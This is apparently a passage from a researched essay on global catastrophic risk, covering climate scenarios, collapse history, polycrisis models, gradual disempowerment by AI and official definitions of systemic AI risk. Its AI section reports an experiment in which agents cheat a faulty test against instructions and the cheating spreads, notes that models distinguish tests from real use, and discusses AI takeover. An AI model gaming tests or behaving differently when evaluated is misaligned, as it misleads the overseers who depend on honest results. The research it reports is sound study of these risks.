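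Kemp and colleagues also disagreed with Pielke about whether frightening research leads to good policy. *Climate Endgame* cites the 1980s discovery that a nuclear war could darken and cool the planet, and credits it with spurring disarmament. Pielke quoted a historian who concluded the opposite, saying that the Reagan administration claimed its arms build-up was the way to prevent such a disaster.

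### What the newer scenarios change

Climate modellers have since replaced the disputed scenarios. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) designed the new set, which will inform the next IPCC assessment. They judged that the highest emission levels in the old set "have become implausible", given climate policies, recent emissions and cheaper renewable energy. In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, Hausfather (2026) ran the old and new scenarios through the same simple climate model.

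| Scenario | Central estimate of warming in 2100 |
|---|---|
| Old highest scenario | 4.7°C |
| Old scenario behind the 2-billion heat figure | 3.7°C |
| New highest scenario (countries roll back climate policies) | 3.3°C |
| New medium scenario (policies stay as they were in 2025) | 2.9°C |

This shows that Burgess and colleagues were right about emissions, since even the new worst case is milder than the scenario behind the heat map. Hausfather attributes only about 0.7°C of the difference in warming between the old highest scenario and the current-policy one to real progress. The rest arises because the old scenario was never very likely.

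*Climate Endgame* defined extreme climate change as 3°C or more by 2100, and if policies stay as they were in 2025, the chance of that is still not far below half. The chance of reaching 4°C is about 3% by 2100, but it rises to 25% by 2150 if emissions continue. The heat map assumed about 2.8°C of warming around 2070. Under the medium scenario, the world would still reach that level, but near the end of the century.

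The new scenarios can't be used to settle the argument about cascades either, because Van Vuuren and colleagues assumed in all of them that climate change does no damage to society. They made this assumption because other researchers will use the results to study that damage, and they acknowledged that it matters most in the hottest scenarios. The calculations therefore leave out the effects of a collapse, which would presumably cut emissions, and of a breakdown of international cooperation, which could raise them.

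### Lessons from past collapses

*Climate Endgame* based part of its case on history, since changes in climate had contributed to the fall of earlier societies. Kemp pursued the subject in a book, *Goliath's Curse* (2025), which looks at how over 400 societies rose and fell during the past five millennia, according to Carrington's *‘Self-termination is most likely’* (2025). They include Cahokia in North America, Tiwanaku in South America, and the empires of Egypt, Rome and China.

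Kemp calls such states Goliaths. According to the book's publisher, Penguin, he argues that growing inequality and concentrated power hollowed them out until an external shock brought them down. Stephen Harold Riggins, who reviewed the book for Peace Magazine (2026), writes that elites drew their power from monopolising decisions and essential resources and from controlling violence and information. Farming helped them, because grain is easy to find and store, and farmers can't move away as easily as hunters can. Kemp estimates that the average large empire lasted only 155 years.

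He also thinks that most people were often better off after a collapse. This is more plausible given his definition of collapse as the fragmentation of systems of power, with losses in hierarchy, population density and energy use. Families who left an oppressive city to farm elsewhere would count as part of its collapse.

Reviewers have disputed both the history and the lessons. Riggins admires the historical chapters but thinks Kemp exaggerates the harm inequality does. A critic excerpted on the review site Book Marks says Kemp admits that the first section contains a lot of educated guesswork, and thinks the thesis later "begins to fray badly". Almost every large state has been very unequal, even in the centuries when it flourished, so a list of unequal states that fell is weak evidence that inequality causes collapse. A proper test would compare them with states where inequality rose just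 as much without a collapse.

Applying these lessons to the whole world is harder still. Kemp puts the chance of a global collapse before 2100 at 20% to 50%. Riggins considers the part about the future the weakest in the book, and suggests that past collapses may be no guide to the future. He notes that Kemp contradicts his own claim that the modern world is "simply an intensification of the past". A column in Scoop quotes Kemp accepting one large difference, which is that a collapse today would be global, while past collapses were regional. *Climate Endgame* had already urged care with premodern cases, because modern trade can bring food to a region whose harvest has failed, though the same networks can also spread a failure.

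The history somewhat supports the idea that unequal, centralised states are fragile. It lends much less support to Kemp's range of 20 to 50%, because no global collapse has ever happened, so there is no rate to calculate. His range rests on judgement, much like the numbers in Ord's table that Cremer and Kemp had distrusted.

### Slow stresses and sudden triggers

Kemp's account of a hollowed-out state and a final shock resembles a more general model from the Cascade Institute, a Canadian research centre. In *Global polycrisis*, Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues (2024) distinguish *stresses* that build up over years or decades, such as debt and climate heating, from *triggers* that happen within days or months, such as a big bankruptcy or a sudden jump in grain prices.

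They picture a system, such as world finance or food supply, as a ball resting in a bowl. Small disturbances push the ball up the side and it rolls back. Stresses make the bowl shallower, so that a trigger that would once have done little can knock the ball out. The system is then in crisis until the ball rolls back or settles in another bowl. The new bowl may be worse, since a society can be stable while poor and repressive.

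Crises in different systems can be linked in three ways. Several systems may suffer from the same stress, as when warming damages both harvests and health. One crisis may set off another. Crises may also worsen each other in a loop. Lawrence and colleagues worry about a loop in which economic turmoil strengthens nationalist strongmen, who abandon international cooperation and so deepen the turmoil. In 2008 and 2009, the financial crisis coincided with limited oil supplies and long-standing strains on food production, causing bankruptcies, higher food prices and unrest in many countries.

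They call such an entanglement a *polycrisis* if crises in several global systems together significantly harm humanity's prospects. A polycrisis need not kill anywhere near 10% of humanity, so most would not be global catastrophes. Some critics say the word hides the business interests behind the world's problems, and others say intersecting crises are nothing new. Lawrence and colleagues agree that polycrises have happened before, but argue that the world is now much more connected. Air freight, for example, grew sixfold between 1980 and 2020.

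The model gives a reason to work on stresses, because they change slowly enough to track, while triggers are mostly unpredictable. But it provides no way to measure how much stability a system has lost. Arnscheidt and colleagues note that the proposed early-warning signs of a tipping point have often been better at explaining past shifts than at predicting new ones. Lawrence and colleagues say that today's crises are certainly connected, but that it is unclear exactly how.

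### Risk, not risks

Research on polycrises mostly concerns disasters well short of global catastrophe, while research on global catastrophe had often treated each hazard separately. In 2025 Arnscheidt and colleagues combined the two approaches in a framework in which catastrophe results from hazards interacting with vulnerabilities.

*Amplification* is the process by which a hazard causes far more damage than its direct impact. In 2021 a container ship ran aground in the Suez Canal and held up billions of dollars' worth of trade. A nuclear war could kill far more people through a cooler climate and failed harvests than through the explosions. Amplification happens after a hazard strikes, unlike vulnerability, which exists beforehand.

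Arnscheidt and colleagues think the potential for amplification has grown because the world is more interconnected, less diverse and more dependent on technology that no single person understands. Connections help with small shocks, since a country with a bad harvest can buy grain abroad, but they make large shocks worse by letting failures spread. Arnscheidt and colleagues borrow the image of 100 ladders leaning against a wall. Tying the ladders together makes each one less likely to fall, but any fall then brings down all of them.

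Suppose each of 100 loose ladders has an independent 1% chance of falling in a given year. On average one falls every year, and the chance of losing all 100 together is practically zero. If the tied row comes down once in 1,000 years, the average loss drops to a tenth of a ladder per year, and anyone who looks only at ordinary years will think the rope is a great success. But there is now a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of losing every ladder.

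*Latent risk* is risk that people create now but that becomes active only under certain later conditions. The main example is a plan to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles, which Cremer and Kemp had also discussed. The danger of sudden warming stays dormant as long as the spraying continues. *Climate Endgame* observes that the typical outcome with spraying might be better than the warming it prevents, but the worst outcome might be worse. A government that compares average outcomes could therefore approve a plan that one worried about worst cases would reject.

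People have created another latent risk by burning the coal and oil that were easiest to reach. Without these fuels, survivors of a collapse might be unable to industrialise again, though they could salvage metal from ruined cities. Small, scattered groups would also be more likely to die out. A catastrophe could therefore lead to extinction even if it left most of the Earth habitable, although Arnscheidt and colleagues stress that any reasoning about life after a collapse is speculative.

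They conclude that "we face global catastrophic risk – not risks", and that hazards are only part of what contributes to it. They offer this as a rule of thumb, and it fits Ord's account of risk factors, whose contributions overlap and so can't be added up. But like the earlier systemic accounts, the framework has no procedure for deciding what to fund first.

Arnscheidt and colleagues concede several limits. Their framework is not a complete causal model, and it still begins with a hazard that strikes with some probability, which is a poor fit for slow or interacting dangers. Talk of a "global system" can also obscure who is responsible, even though only nine states have nuclear weapons and 78 companies and state producers account for over 70% of carbon dioxide emissions to date. Nobody can know the full state of a system this complex, so some surprises are unavoidable, and any institution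 that tries to govern it adds to the complexity and could make things worse.

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, takes a middle course by studying individual hazards but assessing them together, so that it can compare measures that affect several of them at once. It also favours building resilience, for example through food supplies that would help survivors of many kinds of catastrophe.

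## AI risk assessed both ways, 2021 to 2026

Ord's 1 in 10 for "unaligned AI" may cover more than a system that seizes control. He also mentioned a "slow slide into an AI-controlled future", in which people hand over more and more power to AI systems, and the deliberate misuse of very powerful ones. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, Aird listed five kinds of AI problem that the figure might or might not include:

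- systems that don't even try to do what their operators want
- systems that try, but make catastrophic mistakes
- systems that faithfully serve a malicious or power-hungry owner
- systems that give humanity what it thinks it values, rather than what it would value on reflection
- systems that destabilise something else, such as nuclear strategy, as a side effect of doing their job.

Halving the risk of a takeover would remove 5 percentage points if Ord's 10% AI estimate covers only takeover, but 2.5 if half of it is the slow slide. If the estimate leaves out the slow slide, Ord's total may be too low. The extinction forecasts from the 2022 tournament can't supply the missing estimate, because a slow slide might leave everybody alive.

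### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguished two routes to disaster. A *decisive* catastrophe is an abrupt, overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An *accumulative* catastrophe builds up from smaller harms that wear down resilience until a shock that society could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

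Her main example is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have ruined public debate, and criminals can get into important networks through insecure household devices. Constant surveillance has destroyed trust in governments. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Financial markets crash and riots break out. Order is harder to restore because people no longer trust official information, and governments are too busy with their own crises to help each other. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

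A hazard list might include cyberattacks on power grids, but only as a tiny risk, because a blackout doesn't normally destroy a civilisation. In this scenario it does, because of the damage AI has already done. The scenario fits the Cascade Institute's pattern of slow stresses and a sudden trigger, with AI contributing to both. Disinformation and job losses, which researchers usually treat as social problems separate from existential risk, could therefore be early stages of an existential catastrophe.

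Kasirzadeh answers the objection that past collapses didn't end humanity's prospects with the familiar reply that the world is now more connected, and she points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. This makes a worldwide collapse more plausible, but an existential catastrophe also has to be permanent, and the pandemic is poor evidence that a collapse would be. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that accumulated harms could cause a global catastrophe, and she allows for that reading too.

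Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity reflects reality, and proposes monitoring how close critical systems are to their thresholds. She doesn't specify where those thresholds are. Until someone finds them, a monitoring body could report that public trust is falling, but not how much further it can safely fall.

### Gradual disempowerment

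In 2025 Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues described *gradual disempowerment*, a slow route to catastrophe that doesn't need a final shock, or even a collapse. They start from the premise that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials, soldiers and usually some degree of consent. Even cultures have had to keep their members alive and productive to survive. If AI can do all this work better and more cheaply, institutions no longer need people.

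*Gradual disempowerment*, an introduction by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how the process might begin. A financial firm adopts AI traders and beats its rivals, so the rivals adopt them too. Later, a company's board tries to overrule its AI's strategy and the share price falls sharply. Politicians who use AI advisers win elections, and eventually officials understand too little about the systems that run public services to change them. Media companies use AI to make their content more addictive, which gradually changes what people want and how they vote. All these systems follow instructions and need not deceive anyone or seek power, but they pursue measures of success, such as profit or viewing time, that don't quite match what is good for people.

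People can usually use one institution to correct another. Voters can elect a government that regulates a harmful industry, and workers can strike against a bad government. *Position*, the version of the argument that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, holds that this protection could fail because pressures in each area spread to the others. Workers whom AI has replaced can't strike. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies has more reason to listen to those companies and less reason to listen to citizens. AI-made media would also influence what changes voters demand.

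The AI researcher Andrew Critch had described similar "multipolar" futures in 2021. In one, automated companies trade mainly with each other and gradually use up resources humans need to live, although no single system has taken over.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the organisation Forethought, doubts that gradual disempowerment is a separate danger. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that the most convincing versions either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people in power, rather than nobody in control. If human labour became worthless, some people would still own companies and other assets, and could have AI invest their income. Governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. Perhaps dozens of people run the leading states and AI companies. They would have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were losing control, and good reason to cooperate to prevent it.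 Davidson guesses that if developers solve the technical problem of alignment, the disempowerment of all humans is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He also thinks a slow danger leaves more time to respond than a sudden one.

Defenders of the argument reply that formal ownership doesn't guarantee control. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the King's name, but he has very little say in how the government spends it. An AI system that works for a ministry or a corporation might likewise serve the institution rather than the person nominally in charge. Consumers also can't keep culture aligned with their interests if AI-made culture determines what they want to buy. The royal example is imperfect because English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, which looks more like a violent takeover than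 a gradual, peaceful loss of power.

The reply makes it plausible that ordinary citizens would lose influence, but it is less convincing about the most powerful people, unless rivalry stops them from cooperating. Even if Davidson's objection is right, much of the danger remains, because permanent rule by a few owners of AI could be an inescapable dystopia, and so an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition. The remedy would change, however, since technical research matters most if the main problem is misalignment, while limits on the owners matter more if it is concentrated power.

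*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises both slow scenarios more broadly for including many feedback loops that make matters worse and none that slow the process down. This is a serious omission, because people who lose their jobs or their privacy can organise, and political movements can change how a society uses a technology. Such resistance makes a smooth slide to disaster less likely, but it doesn't necessarily make the future safer, because the conflict could be destructive too. Jedlička thinks the mere expectation of advanced AI might cause great social upheaval before the technology arrives.

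A hazard-based method can represent gradual disempowerment. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats AI with general capabilities as the hazard, the displacement of human labour as the event, and the loss of human autonomy as the consequence. But many people would welcome that hazard for its benefits, so preventing it is an unattractive option. The paper concludes that much of the risk management would have to come later, by shaping how society integrates AI and helping people still meet their basic needs.

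### Testing agents in groups

Researchers can already study some of these interactions in the laboratory. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) examined how cheating spreads between AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human direction. The agents worked on programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty and rejected correct code. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code designed to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

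For the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, all running the same OpenAI model. Each agent worked on one problem for five rounds and could see the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code, which left 191 free to do either.

Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30%, or about 57 of the 191 agents, three rounds later. When they posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12%.

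Testing one copy of the model would have given little hint of this. In another of Vaid's experiments, agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. At that rate, about 13 of 191 agents would have cheated. In teams of 256 that had no earlier work to look at, only 2 of 159 agents cheated, so the size of the group wasn't the cause. The model was the same throughout, and the difference came from what the agents had seen. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that saw them went on to cheat.

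The experiment suggests that a model can look safe when an assessor tests it alone and still behave badly in a group. It is not evidence that AI will make societies collapse. The task was a programming exercise with one faulty test, and Vaid had planted the first cheater. None of the agents in the networks cheated when they moved on to a second problem. Models also differed, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rule in every case in the smaller experiments. Simple warnings greatly slowed the spread of cheating, and a real society also has people and institutions that can step in.

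### What officials mean by "systemic risk"

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, defines "systemic risks" as risks that stem from the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. Such a risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products and services built on the models. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations.

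This definition mentions society and the spread of harm, but it begins with what a model can do. The EU's 2025 code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, names four systemic risks that signatories to its safety chapter must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of human control over AI
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation.

The four risks the code names are largely hazards. None of them concerns how many hospitals or banks depend on the same model, or what would happen if that model failed. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to society as a whole, so the code leaves room for a broader assessment.

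The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, uses the term differently. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines systemic risks as those that result from the widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society and the economy. It treats them separately from malicious use, where someone uses AI to do harm, and malfunctions, where AI itself goes wrong. The first edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), had the same three categories but covered more subjects.

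| Category | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content, manipulation of public opinion, cyberattacks, biological and chemical attacks | AI-generated content and crime, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks |
| Malfunctions | Unreliability, bias, loss of control | Unreliability, loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour markets, global divide in AI research, market concentration and single points of failure, environment, privacy, copyright | Labour markets, human autonomy |

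The new edition concentrates on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and is meant to complement wider assessments, such as the work of a United Nations scientific panel. That division of labour is sensible, but the new edition also dropped the separate section on market concentration and single points of failure, the item on the list most like a vulnerability. The new section on autonomy covers individuals' dependence on AI. Bengio and colleagues report early evidence that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking and lead people to trust its output without enough checking.

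The 2026 edition also has a full section on societal resilience, which the first edition did not have. The section argues that risks come from a model's interactions with people, organisations and institutions as well as from the model itself. Although the 2026 edition lists fewer systemic risks than the first, it gives more attention to systemic remedies.

### What each approach would measure

Hazard-by-hazard assessors of AI rely heavily on capability tests. They might check whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, or help a novice make a biological weapon. If the result crosses a threshold the developer set in advance, the developer is supposed to add safeguards or hold the model back. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frameworks for managing such risks in 2025. That year, several developers released models with extra safeguards because they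 couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

A threshold is useful because it specifies when a particular company should act. But models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a test can miss a dangerous capability. Vaid suggests that evaluators also let agents see the graded work of other agents. The test would then cover some interactions between agents, but not those between AI and the rest of society.

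Suppose hospitals in two countries use the same model to schedule operations and check prescriptions. In one country, they all buy it from a single supplier, and staff no longer know how to do the work without it. In the other, hospitals use several suppliers and staff practise working by hand. A capability test gives the same result for both, although an outage would do far more damage in the first country. A systemic assessor would measure how concentrated the suppliers are, how much hospitals depend on them and how quickly normal service could resume.

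Some researchers have begun to look for dependence in how people use AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines patterns of disempowerment in real use and connects them to Kulveit and colleagues' scenario. It argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with fully independent AI. If such teams win because they are more efficient, but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from those values while people still appear to be doing it. An assessor could look for this drift before AI replaces anyone.

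Other proposals aim to reduce the harm once a capability has spread. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi and colleagues argued that restricting dangerous capabilities gets harder as more developers become able to build them. They proposed that societies also adapt, reducing the harm a capability causes at a given level of spread. A society can discourage harmful uses, stop those uses from causing harm, or limit and repair the damage afterwards. With AI-generated election propaganda, for example, a country could punish the people behind it, help voters recognise it, and correct false claims quickly. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, has promoted related research under the name "systemic safety", including the use of AI to strengthen cyberdefence and improve institutions' decisions.

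Bengio and colleagues sort resilience measures by whether they help a society resist a shock, keep working during it, recover from it or adapt afterwards. Against cyberattacks, an organisation can require a second proof of identity at login, divide its network so that an infection stays in one part, and keep offline backups. Governments can require organisations to report incidents so that others can learn from them. Most of these precautions would help whether or not the attacker used AI.

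Recovery is hard to measure one system at a time. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work. Similarly, a hospital that tests only its own backups could overestimate how quickly it would recover from an AI supplier's failure if its pharmacy or ambulance service relies on the same supplier.

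Britain's AI Security Institute has funded work of this kind, offering seed grants of up to £200,000 for projects that protect societal systems, from a total budget of up to £4 million. By comparison, private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to a set of causes that includes AI resilience. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence about how well resilience measures work against harms from AI, and many of the measures are at an early stage or have not been systematically evaluated.
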